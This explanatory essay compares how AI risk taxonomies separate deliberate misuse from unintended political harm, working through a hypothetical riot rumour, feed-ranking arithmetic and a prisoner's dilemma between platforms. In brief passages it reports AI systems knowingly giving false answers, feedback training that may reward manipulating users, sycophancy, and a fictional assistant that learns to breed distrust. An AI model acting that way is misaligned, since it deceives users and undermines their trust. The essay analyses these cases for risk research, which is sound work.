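# Deliberate misuse and unintended social instability in the classification of AI risks

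## What separates misuse from harm caused by ordinary use?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm when someone uses it to hurt others, or when people use it for its normal purposes without intending harm. Researchers, companies and governments sort such harms with risk taxonomies, which group possible harms by cause, actor, timing or effect. Many put deliberate misuse in its own category and unintended harms elsewhere.

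When a criminal clones the voice of a victim's relative to extract money, the harm is easy to classify as misuse. Political harms such as hatred between groups, distrust of elections and riots are harder to classify because they grow out of the behaviour of many people at once. The AI systems involved include some that users rarely think of as AI, especially the software that orders posts in a social media feed. Twitter (now X) originally showed posts from the accounts a user followed, with the newest first. In 2016 it began using machine learning to rank them for each user, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021).

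### The basic terms

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". They exclude accidents and incompetent use, because both lack the intention. A council officer who carelessly copies a chatbot's wrong figures into a public notice has not misused the system under this definition. Anderljung and Hazell also concede that people's values decide what counts as harmful, so misuse is a contentious and political concept. They therefore keep to cases that large parts of society would regard as harmful. This approach works better for toxins than for propaganda, because propaganda's supporters may regard it as ordinary campaigning.

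Other papers define misuse differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines it as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition would exclude a government that builds its own surveillance model and uses it as planned, though Anderljung and Hazell list domestic surveillance by authoritarian governments among their examples. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) uses a broader definition that includes both malicious and accidental misuse. It also quotes the draft EU AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, even without ill will. Of these definitions, Anderljung and Hazell's most clearly separates misuse from unintended harm.

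Malfunctions are a separate issue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Its examples include a chatbot fabricating information, which researchers call a hallucination when the chatbot presents the false information as fact.

Harm from ordinary use occurs when people use a deployed system for its normal purposes and no one intends the harm. The system may be malfunctioning or working exactly as designed. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that misuse can also occur when a system works perfectly. Checking whether the system worked therefore cannot show whether anyone misused it.

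Amplification means that a system gives content more reach than the content would have had under some stated comparison. *Lecture II* (2024), a discussion of how platforms distribute attention, notes that the concept presupposes a baseline and that the right one is hard to pin down. Twitter's researchers kept a randomly selected control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a reverse-chronological feed and compared it with the personalised one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies a similar measure to two feeds that X offers to the same account, "For You", which an algorithm ranks, and "Following", which is chronological. If a certain kind of post made up 3% of the first feed and 2% of the second, its amplification would be 50%. Even the chronological feed might amplify a great deal if the baseline were a town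 where people pass on news only by telephone.

Social instability occurs when the conditions for peaceful politics weaken, for example when hostility between groups rises, people lose trust in elections, or unrest breaks out. The term refers to the effect, whatever its cause.

### One rumour in three versions

Suppose a man stabs several people in a town. The police arrest him but do not release his name. By the next morning a false claim is spreading that he came from the local hostel for asylum seekers, and that night a crowd gathers there and breaks the windows. Months later, many townspeople still distrust the police, and the hostel's residents avoid the town centre.

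In version A, a foreign operator plants the rumour for an organisation that wants unrest in the country. He has a language model write a fake local news report and dozens of comments in the voices of residents, then posts them from fake local accounts. This is an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to change the opinions or behaviour of a public.

Version B has no operator. A frightened resident mishears a conversation in a shop and posts a warning about a nearby stabbing. Neighbours believe it and share it. The platform uses engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is predicted to click, reply, share or otherwise react. The alarming post scores well, so it appears at the top of the feeds of people who have never heard of the first poster.

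In version C, a resident asks a chatbot who carried out the attack. No reliable answer is public yet, but the chatbot gives a fluent, detailed answer that is false. The resident passes it on, believing it is true.

The ranking step in version B is simple enough to work through. X published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt it for a simulation. For each post, a model predicts the probability *p* of each kind of reaction *k*. The system multiplies every probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

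S = Σ w_k p_k

In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. This example uses invented probabilities and ignores all other reactions. If a user has a 30% chance of liking a rumour, a 20% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying, the rumour scores 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.485. A police appeal with a 5% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.025 + 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.45. The rumour ranks higher because its greater chances of a like or a repost outweigh its smaller chance of a reply. X's weights of August 2026 cut the value of a reply to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the rumour would score 0.40 and the appeal 0.195.

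The people at the platform who chose the weights need not have had a stabbing, or this town, in mind, but Li and Gao argue that they could have chosen differently. In their simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sources, or increased it. Holding back posts that were unlikely to draw replies or quotations did reduce it. These results apply to a reconstruction of the 2023 system, not to X's live feed.

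A close parallel occurred in Britain between 30 July and 7 August 2024, when anti-immigration riots followed the killing of three children in Southport. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee attributed the riots partly to false claims on social media. It also cited Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which said they showed the role "algorithmic recommendations" can play in a crisis. The Independent reported that millions of people viewed a post falsely identifying the attacker, and that the police did not say it was false until the next day. One senior MP blamed "bad actors" for exploiting the tragedy, and the authorities for a silence that let false claims spread. These explanations may all be partly right.

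### Prevention, blame and proof

The hypothetical town suffers the same damage in each case, but different people could have stopped it. For the planted rumour, Anderljung and Hazell's "Misuse Chain" helps identify them. It divides misuse into three stages: an actor acquires the capabilities he needs, the misuse does harm, and others respond. The company behind the language model could have checked who its customer was or refused his requests. The platform could have required proof of identity before he opened dozens of accounts. A court could punish him later, if it could reach him.

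None of this would have helped in version B, where the residents are genuine customers with genuine accounts. They could have waited for confirmation, and the platform could have ranked posts by another rule. In version C, the chatbot's developer had the best opportunity to prevent the harm, by training the system to state that it had no reliable information. Bengio and colleagues caution that current techniques reduce such failures, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

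Some measures, such as a prompt police statement or slowing the spread of divisive content in general, would have helped whatever the source of the rumour. Anderljung and Hazell include the second among their remedies for misuse, although it would work just as well on a sincere mistake. The cause of the rumour matters most for measures that act before the claim reaches the feed.

Blame is clearest for the foreign operator, who lied and wanted the riot. The residents in version B, apart from those who broke windows, were careless at worst. Software cannot bear blame, so the remaining responsibility lies with the people who designed and approved the ranking rule. How much they bear depends partly on whether they foresaw this kind of result. Theorists who write about structural risk, meaning risk that would remain even if any single actor behaved differently, doubt that looking for a culprit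 is much use in such cases. In version C, the person who asked the question did nothing unusual, and the complaint is against the company that released a product prone to making things up.

Investigators would also need different evidence for each case, much of it privately held. They could identify the operator from account registrations, login records and the language model company's logs. To determine the feed's role, they would have to compare how far the rumour spread with how far it would have spread under another ranking, which the platform can do far more easily than an outsider. The proof of version C is a single conversation, stored on one resident's phone and the chatbot company's servers. Without these records, all three cases look much alike from outside, because in each one real people in the town are sharing something false.

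That affects statistics on misuse. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) classified 9,001 AI incidents with the help of language models and a written codebook. The codebook places fabricated political media under disinformation, a form of misuse, if a campaign, network, state actor or named political group produced or spread them. A single fake with no identified actor goes under "false or misleading information", which the codebook describes as content that misled people without anyone intending to deceive. The operator's fake news report, found on its own, would therefore count as an unintended harm until investigators identified him, and then as misuse. The rule is reasonable because coders cannot assume a culprit, but it makes the number of recorded misuse cases depend partly on how often investigators identify who was responsible.

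### What "intentional" describes

Much confusion about the boundary arises because "intentional" can describe an act, a harm or a design choice. In version B, people shared the posts intentionally but did not intend the harm. The choice to rank posts by expected reactions was also intentional, but its purpose was to increase engagement, not to cause a riot. Two observers may therefore agree on every fact even if one calls the episode unintended and the other calls it the result of deliberate decisions.

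In version A, the operator intended both the posting and the riot. His success also depended on the feed, which the platform's engineers had designed deliberately but without sharing his purpose, and they may have been horrified by the result. In version C, the developer chose to release the chatbot and the resident chose to ask a question, but nobody chose the false answer.

Small changes to the story separate these meanings further. If the operator in version A wants advertising income and does not care whether anyone riots, he still intends to deceive. He therefore misuses the language model if deception is the harm in question, but the unrest is a by-product. If a resident in version B shares the rumour to bring a crowd to the hostel, she acts maliciously even though she sincerely believes it. A label such as "misuse" or "unintended" is incomplete unless the person using it specifies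 whose intention is meant, and about what.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from earlier documents, codes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but reports that its sources often left intent ambiguous or unstated. Sources presented the risk that AI concentrates power and distributes benefits unfairly as intentional in 35% of cases, unintentional in 33% and other in 31%. People may also expect an outcome without wanting it. For example, a company may expect its feed to spread rumours sometimes but wish that it did not.

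### Two questions

The first question is whether anyone can distinguish misuse from unintended harm when the harm is political. The distinction is clear in the rumour example because each version has one cause by design. Real cases can have several, as Southport did. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes, and Bengio and colleagues state that their own categories are not mutually exclusive.

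The second is whether drawing the line changes which harms researchers study, which ones governments regulate, and which ones companies try to reduce. Even a blurred line could have large effects if budgets and laws follow it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates how this might happen. Its measures for intentional risks include identity checks on customers, the disruption of malicious users and stronger security. For unintentional risks it lists better accountability and the analysis of what caused a failure. An analysis of version B might find no failure, since the feed did what its designers wanted. British legislators have identified a similar gap in the law. According to Computer Weekly's *UK online safety regime ineffective on misinformation, MPs say*, the Commons committee concluded that the Online Safety Act fails to deal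 with the algorithmic amplification of misinformation that is "legal but harmful".

Companies' risk disclosures also give reason to doubt that intent determines which harms get attention. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that companies must make to American investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of "social system harms", the category in the data closest to social instability. That category includes both deliberate disinformation and the gradual pollution of public information, so the companies mostly left out intended and unintended harms alike. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that when a harm falls on everyone, no single victim can hold the company to account, so the harm seldom becomes a financial risk that investors need to know about.

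## How do the main taxonomies of AI risk divide the two?

Nearly every taxonomy of AI risk has a category for misuse, and the planted rumour in version A of the example usually belongs there. The taxonomies differ more on version B, in which worried neighbours and a ranking rule spread an honest mistake. Depending on the taxonomy, version B is misinformation, a careless product, a structural risk, or not covered at all. They differ because some sort risks by cause, and others by the intentions of the system's builders, the available remedies, or the damage.

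### Causes and timing

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy produced an early scheme in the mid-2010s. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, describes it as covering risks that arise intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment, either before or after deployment, which gives six categories.

Version A belongs in the cell for intentional harm after deployment, because the operator uses a finished language model for his own purpose. Version C is a mistake, and it arises before deployment if the developer's training left the chatbot prone to inventing answers. Version B is a mistake from before deployment if the engineers chose poor weights, but a risk from the environment after deployment if the ranking rule was reasonable and panic in the town made it dangerous.

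Critch and Russell object that the grid does not cover every case, because it assumes the creators of a system share one intention. Suppose the rumour starts on one company's platform, another company's search engine picks it up, and a third company's chatbot repeats it. Each company had its own purpose, so there is no single intention to classify.

*The AI risk repository*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain, also records causes and timing, but adds a separate classification by type of harm. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. The researchers give each risk three causal codes:

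- Entity: whether a decision or action by people or by an AI system causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the harm is an expected outcome.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each code can also take the value "other", mostly for risks that the original source described ambiguously. Under "entity", it also covers harms that arise from interactions between people and AI systems.

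The researchers had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks. They coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the remaining 30% or so, the source did not make the intention clear. Deliberate and accidental harms therefore seem to appear in taxonomies about equally often. The counts do not measure how often either kind of harm happens or how serious it is, and they can include the same danger several times when documents overlap.

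Version A is easy to code because a human causes the harm intentionally, after deployment. In version C, the entity is the AI system and the harm is unintentional. Version B is also unintentional, but one coder might blame the residents who shared the post and another the system that ranked it, so "Other" is probably the best code for the entity. The MIT researchers acknowledge that assigning risks to either people or AI simplifies cases in which the two interact, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would code new risks consistently.

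Their classification by harm has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Version A goes under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", in the domain for malicious actors. Version C goes under "false or misleading information", which covers systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect information. Version B also goes there because the system spread the rumour, even though a resident wrote it.

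The subdomain closest to social instability is "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". Its definition mentions weakened social cohesion and political processes, but only as effects of personalised, AI-generated misinformation. A feed could also deepen hostility by promoting accurate but infuriating posts written by people, and the definition does not cover this case. The nearest alternative is "exposure to toxic content", which lists inflammatory political speech among its examples.

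This gap may reflect the documents the researchers worked with. Of the 74 documents, 13 focused on large language models, ten on generative AI and eight on general-purpose AI, while 27 did not define the kind of AI they covered. Writers who have chatbots in mind will naturally worry more about what a system generates than about how it ranks what people write.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has a shorter list of causes and covers only catastrophes. The four causes are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Version A is a small case of malicious use. Version B might come under the AI race if the platform adopted its ranking rule to keep up with rivals, and version C might come under organisational risks if the developer tested its chatbot carelessly. The example includes neither fact.

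### The creators' intentions

Critch and Russell's own scheme sorts risks by accountability. They borrow the method of fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers work through a series of questions whose answers cover every possibility. There are five questions and six types of risk:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the risk is type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
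2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is type 4, "willful indifference".
5. Were the creators mainly acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is type 6, state weaponisation.

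*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this scheme as resting on the presence or absence of intent to cause harm. Classifying version A also depends on whose intent counts. The scheme's questions concern the people who created the AI, but the foreign operator who wants a riot used a language model built by a company that intended no harm. Taken literally, the questions would put version A in type 3 or type 4, alongside products that went wrong, rather than in type 5 or type 6, the obvious places for it. Critch and Russell plainly want to cover deliberate misuse, so it is probably better to treat someone who turns a system into a weapon as one of its creators.

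Version B also belongs in type 3 or type 4, depending on what the platform's staff expected. Two of Critch and Russell's invented stories show how the same kind of product can move from one type to the other.

In the first, a technology company with over a billion users releases an assistant that suggests replies to emails and privately explains the reason for each one. The assistant learns from which suggestions users send, and they send more when the explanations make them nervous, for instance by pointing out that a friend might take offence. The assistant therefore learns to encourage secrecy and caution, and after some years many people become excessively distrustful of one another. Nobody at the company wanted or expected this, so the harm is type 3.

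In the other story, which illustrates type 4 harm, a company automatically tests changes to its product to see which ones attract more users. It gains users by leading people to create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the strategy is profitable and the company never finds a convenient time to change it. An outside audit is inconclusive because the testing system is too opaque.

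Both companies reward their software for use and damage relations between people as a side effect. The important difference is that staff at the second company had raised the problem. If engineers at the platform in version B had warned their managers about rumours, the case for type 4 would be stronger. The classification of version C similarly depends on whether the developer regarded invented answers as a substantial risk to society.

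Type 1 would suit version B only if nobody were primarily accountable for the technology, but the feed in version B has an owner. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) for the idea that automated processes can cause harm when nobody is primarily accountable. They give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market.

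Critch and Russell's scheme covers only harm to a whole society, including harm to individuals and groups when it is sufficiently widespread. A riot in one town might not qualify by itself.

### Available remedies

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, researchers at Google DeepMind group risks into four areas according to the measures that would reduce them. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but say the four areas apply to AI in general.

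Misuse, the first area, needs defences against a hostile user. The other three are:

- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" has a broad meaning here and includes biases that training instilled.
- Mistakes: the system's outputs directly cause harm, but the system did not know that they would.
- Structural risks: harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

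Version A is misuse. Version C looks like a mistake, but DeepMind's examples of misalignment include a system that gives confident answers it "knows" to be incorrect. Version C would therefore be closer to misalignment if the chatbot's internal workings contained a signal that it had no reliable answer, though the resident could not tell this from reading the answer.

Version B seems structural because no single neighbour caused the riot. Yet the definition of a structural risk excludes any harm that a change to one system's safety controls would have prevented. One of Li and Gao's simulated adjustments to X's feed suggests that the platform might have been able to make such a change, although less exposure to dubious posts does not guarantee that a crowd stays at home. Version B is not clearly a mistake either, because the feed caused harm only through the decisions of many people. It falls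 between the two areas. The researchers allow for this, stating that their list is not a categorisation and that the areas neither cover everything nor exclude one another.

In "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", Google DeepMind researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well when there is no adversary, and because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They set structural risks aside because these form "a much bigger category", each one often needs its own solution, and an AI developer has little power over the norms and institutions involved. They add that some of their technical work could still help with structural risks. If developers can train a model to follow almost any specification, governments can regulate models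 to meet standards that are hard to state exactly.

These are sensible reasons for an AI company to divide up its own work, but they do not imply that structural risks are small. Governments have less reason to set those risks aside because they can change norms and institutions. The paper also covers only harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, which excludes most political harms, whatever their cause.

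The paper lists political instability under misuse, as the risk that bad actors could use AI to make political persuasion cheaper or better and so destabilise democracies or societies. A chatbot that shifted its users' political views without anyone intending it to would need a different heading.

### The damage

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by a programme co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, sorts risks mainly by their effects. Its five areas are misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structural risks, and catastrophic and existential risks.

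The World Internet Conference's scheme has a separate area for misuse, but does not put every deliberate act there. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video (a realistic AI-generated fake) falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The video was deliberate, but the conference uses it to illustrate information integrity. Its example of misuse is a series of messages in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials. Both cases involved faking a political figure, but the criminals wanted access to accounts, sensitive information or money, while the Irish video damaged public debate.

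All three versions of the rumour can therefore go under information integrity, which covers producing and spreading false or misleading content on a large scale. Version A also fits under misuse, because that area includes harm to social order. According to the report, one incident often involves several areas.

Feeds come up again under social cognition and structural risks, which covers harms that build up over long periods. The listed sources of these harms include "content recommendations", changing jobs, the use of AI in education and dependence on tools. The false claim about the hostel would be an information integrity problem on the night it spread, but if years of similar posts changed how the townspeople judged their neighbours, that would belong under social cognition.

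The main division is between sudden and gradual harm. The recommended responses follow this division, and neither requires anyone to establish intent first. For harm that spreads quickly but stays fairly local in each incident, the recommended response is rapid and includes coordination among platforms. For harm that could be widespread but accumulates slowly, it is long-term monitoring and early adjustment.

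The paper rates the current harm from information integrity risks as substantial and that from social cognition and structural risks as limited. These qualitative judgements draw partly on a database of incidents reported in the media. Such a database favours sudden harms, such as a fake video, over gradual ones, such as a slow loss of trust between neighbours, because journalists can more easily report a harm that happens on a particular day.

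### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the best-known three-part division. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Their risk chapter has three parts:

- Malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
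- Malfunctions: reliability problems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

"Systemic" here refers to risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI, though the EU AI Act uses the term differently.

By this definition, political effects of ordinary use should count as systemic. If millions of people used chatbots for news and slowly came to trust elections less, the cause would be widespread deployment. But the systemic part covers only jobs and autonomy. Under autonomy, the executive summary lists weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in AI outputs, and loneliness among a small share of people who use AI companions. These could all eventually affect politics, but the summary does not mention elections, polarisation or unrest.

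The political material is mostly under "Influence and manipulation", in the part on malicious use. This section first distinguishes the deliberate use of AI to manipulate others from unintentional harms, such as dependence on AI, and then covers the unintentional harms briefly. Several studies have found that products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, can create psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues add that the spread of manipulative AI-generated content could erode public trust in information systems, an effect they describe as "at a systemic level". They also suggest that training a model on human feedback may inadvertently reward it for manipulating users.

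The section briefly covers unintended political harm. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrate on misuse, but that much of their evidence also applies to the other risks. The experiments they review support this. One, with 2,190 participants, studied conversations with an AI system about conspiracy theories the participants believed, and their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues call this an example of arguably beneficial persuasion. Such experiments measure how far a system can change people's minds, which matters whether the system is run by a propagandist, a researcher or a company that has given no thought to politics.

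Most of the remedies in the section do not depend on intent either, even though the topic is classified under malicious use. They include training models to be truthful or to support users' wellbeing, monitoring their outputs for manipulation, and teaching people about AI. Bengio and colleagues are cautious about all of them, and report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

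Version A goes under malicious use and version C under malfunctions. Version B has no place in the report's categories because the report concerns general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, and the ranking system performs only one. The section on manipulation does call for research into AI systems that distribute content, such as those on social media platforms, but it presents this as a gap in the evidence about manipulation.

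The scope has also narrowed since the first edition, in January 2025. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues hope it will complement broader work such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Their examples of issues dropped since the 2025 edition are bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Polarisation and trust in elections are not among these examples, so the narrower scope does not clearly explain why the systemic part omits them. They also report that research on manipulation has moved since the first edition from mass misleading content to subtler effects, such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. As a result, the section still headed malicious use now covers more cases of ordinary use.

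The three categories overlap and are not exhaustive, and the writers warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. The headings therefore do not prove that the writers consider unintended political harm unimportant, though readers who use the contents page as a checklist may get that impression.

### The rumour under each scheme

| Scheme | Version A: planted rumour | Version B: honest mistake in a ranked feed | Version C: chatbot's false answer |
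|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, as Critch and Russell describe his scheme | Intentional, after deployment | Mistake before deployment, or environment after it | Mistake, before deployment |
| *The AI risk repository*, by cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | Probably "other", unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| *The AI risk repository*, by harm | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | False or misleading information | False or misleading information |
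| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Malicious use | No clear place | No clear place |
| Critch and Russell | Type 5 or 6, if the operator counts as a creator | Type 3 or 4, depending on what the platform expected | Type 3 or 4, depending on what the developer expected |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse | Between structural risk and mistake | Mistake, or misalignment if the system "knew" |
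| World Internet Conference | Information integrity, and misuse | Information integrity, with gradual effects under social cognition | Information integrity |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Outside the scope | Malfunction |

These placements apply each scheme's definitions to an invented case, and another reader might change some of them. Readers would probably disagree most about the column for version B, because several placements there depend on facts that an outsider would struggle to establish, such as what the platform's staff expected or whether another ranking rule would have kept the rumour from spreading.

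### Omissions and other names

A taxonomy may lack a heading for a harm for several reasons. The harm may be outside its scope, as unintended political harm is for Bengio and colleagues. It may be covered under another heading, as the erosion of public trust is in their section on malicious use. Or researchers may name a category and then set it aside, as DeepMind's do with structural risks. Someone searching for work on unintended political harm would find little in the first and third cases, but in the second could find useful evidence under a heading for a different kind of harm.

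Taxonomies often classify social instability under other names. Critch and Russell mention misinformation and injustice as possible results of wilful indifference, so a reader looking for political harm would have to look under the side effects of profit-seeking. The World Internet Conference places recommendation systems in the same area as youth employment and school mathematics. The MIT researchers place weakened social cohesion under misinformation. None of these schemes uses the word "polarisation" in its category definitions.

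The MIT researchers also found that the frameworks they studied covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, ranging from one to 20. Since taxonomies commonly omit harms, an omission alone is weak evidence that the writers judged the harm unimportant.

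## Can a technology cause harm when nobody misuses it and nothing breaks?

Version B of the rumour is hard to place in most taxonomies because the residents who shared it meant no harm and the feed worked as its designers intended. The idea of structural risk covers cases like this. It goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that a technology can make harm more likely by changing what it is sensible for people to do.

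### The last step before the harm

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing, most people divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Accidents in this sense are close to what Bengio and colleagues call malfunctions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the ideas of misuse and accident both draw attention to the last step before the harm, where a person used the technology badly or a system failed. This focus leads to remedies such as ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and a government that looks only at the last step will miss earlier chances to intervene.

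Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the European railway system before the First World War as an example of a longer causal chain. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies, and ruled out partial mobilisation as a precaution. A government that feared an attack had little time to find out what its neighbours intended. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped turn a series of defensive decisions into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The example therefore shows how a technology could cause harm in this way, but is weak evidence that the railways did.

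### Influence in both directions

AI could change people's circumstances as the railways may have done. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state having enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a state might no longer be sure that its weapons would survive. In a crisis, even a state with no wish for war might escalate early. AI would have made war more likely, even if it played no part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

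People's circumstances also affect how they build and use AI. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that feature off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

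The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, finished its inquiry nine months after the article appeared, and its findings are more complicated. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The commentators who blamed the software were therefore partly right. But Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. With those systems on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

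The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the car's human operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Its statement of causes does not mention competition. Market pressure may explain the choices Uber's engineers made, but the crash also involved a system that failed and an employee who was not paying attention.

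### The one-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural perspective from the misuse and accident perspectives by asking whether the level of risk would stay about the same if any one agent had behaved differently. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and preventing an accident means making an engineer more careful or competent. Both approaches assume that a change in one agent's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm, which the structural perspective denies for many situations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

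The Uber crash fails this test. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact, and Volvo's simulations suggest that leaving its braking system on would probably have helped too.

The answer changes if the test is whether someone else in the same job would have acted differently. If Uber had hired different engineers, they would have faced the same rivals and the same new chief executive, and might have turned off the same brake. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member not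 to come.

Deciding what counts as one agent is also difficult. A single engineer at Uber might have been able to change little, but the company could have kept automatic emergency braking enabled and supervised its operators properly. The same risk can therefore look structural to someone inside a company and like bad management to someone outside it.

### Two competing feeds

The story of version B does not mention the platform's rivals. Suppose there are two feeds, A and B, with 10 million users each. Both promote hostile posts because users react to them, and both make a profit of £1 per user per year. A feed that stops promoting these posts makes £1.20 per user, because advertisers pay more to appear in calmer surroundings. But if only one feed stops, 80% of its users move to the other. All these figures are invented. They give the following yearly profits, in millions of pounds:

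| | B promotes hostile posts | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A promotes hostile posts** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 18, B earns 2.4 |
| **A stops** | A earns 2.4, B earns 18 | A earns 12, B earns 12 |

Feeds A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by promoting hostile posts, whatever the other does. If B promotes them, A earns 10 by doing the same and 2.4 by stopping. If B stops, A earns 18 by promoting them and 12 by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both keep promoting hostile posts and earn 10 each, though they would earn 12 each if both stopped.

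The public also benefits little if only one feed stops promoting hostile posts. Suppose each user sees ten hostile posts a day on a feed that promotes them and two on a feed that does not. While both feeds promote them, users see 200 million a day. If only A stops, its remaining 2 million users see 4 million and B's 18 million users see 180 million, so the total falls by 8%, to 184 million. If both stopped, it would fall to 40 million. This risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

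These results depend heavily on how many users leave. If only 30% left, A would still earn less by stopping alone (8.4 instead of 10), but users would see 144 million hostile posts a day, 28% fewer than before. One company could then reduce the harm a good deal by itself, so the risk would not count as structural under the test, even though competition would still discourage the company from acting.

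If 10% of users left, A would earn 10.8 by stopping, which is more than it earns now. The break-even point is one user in six. If fewer leave, the extra advertising income outweighs the lost users, and each feed earns more by stopping whatever the other does. No agreement or law would then be needed. Whether real users would stay is an empirical question. So is the effect of hostile posts on the people who see them, which a later section examines.

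Zwetsloot and Dafoe are hopeful about cooperation because structural risks are shared, so even competitors can gain by reducing them. The two feeds would gain by stopping together, but only because calmer posts earn an extra 20 pence per user. If both kinds of post earned £1 per user, the feeds would earn 10 each whether both promoted hostile posts or both stopped. They would then have no financial reason to seek an agreement, though the people who live near the hostel would still want one.

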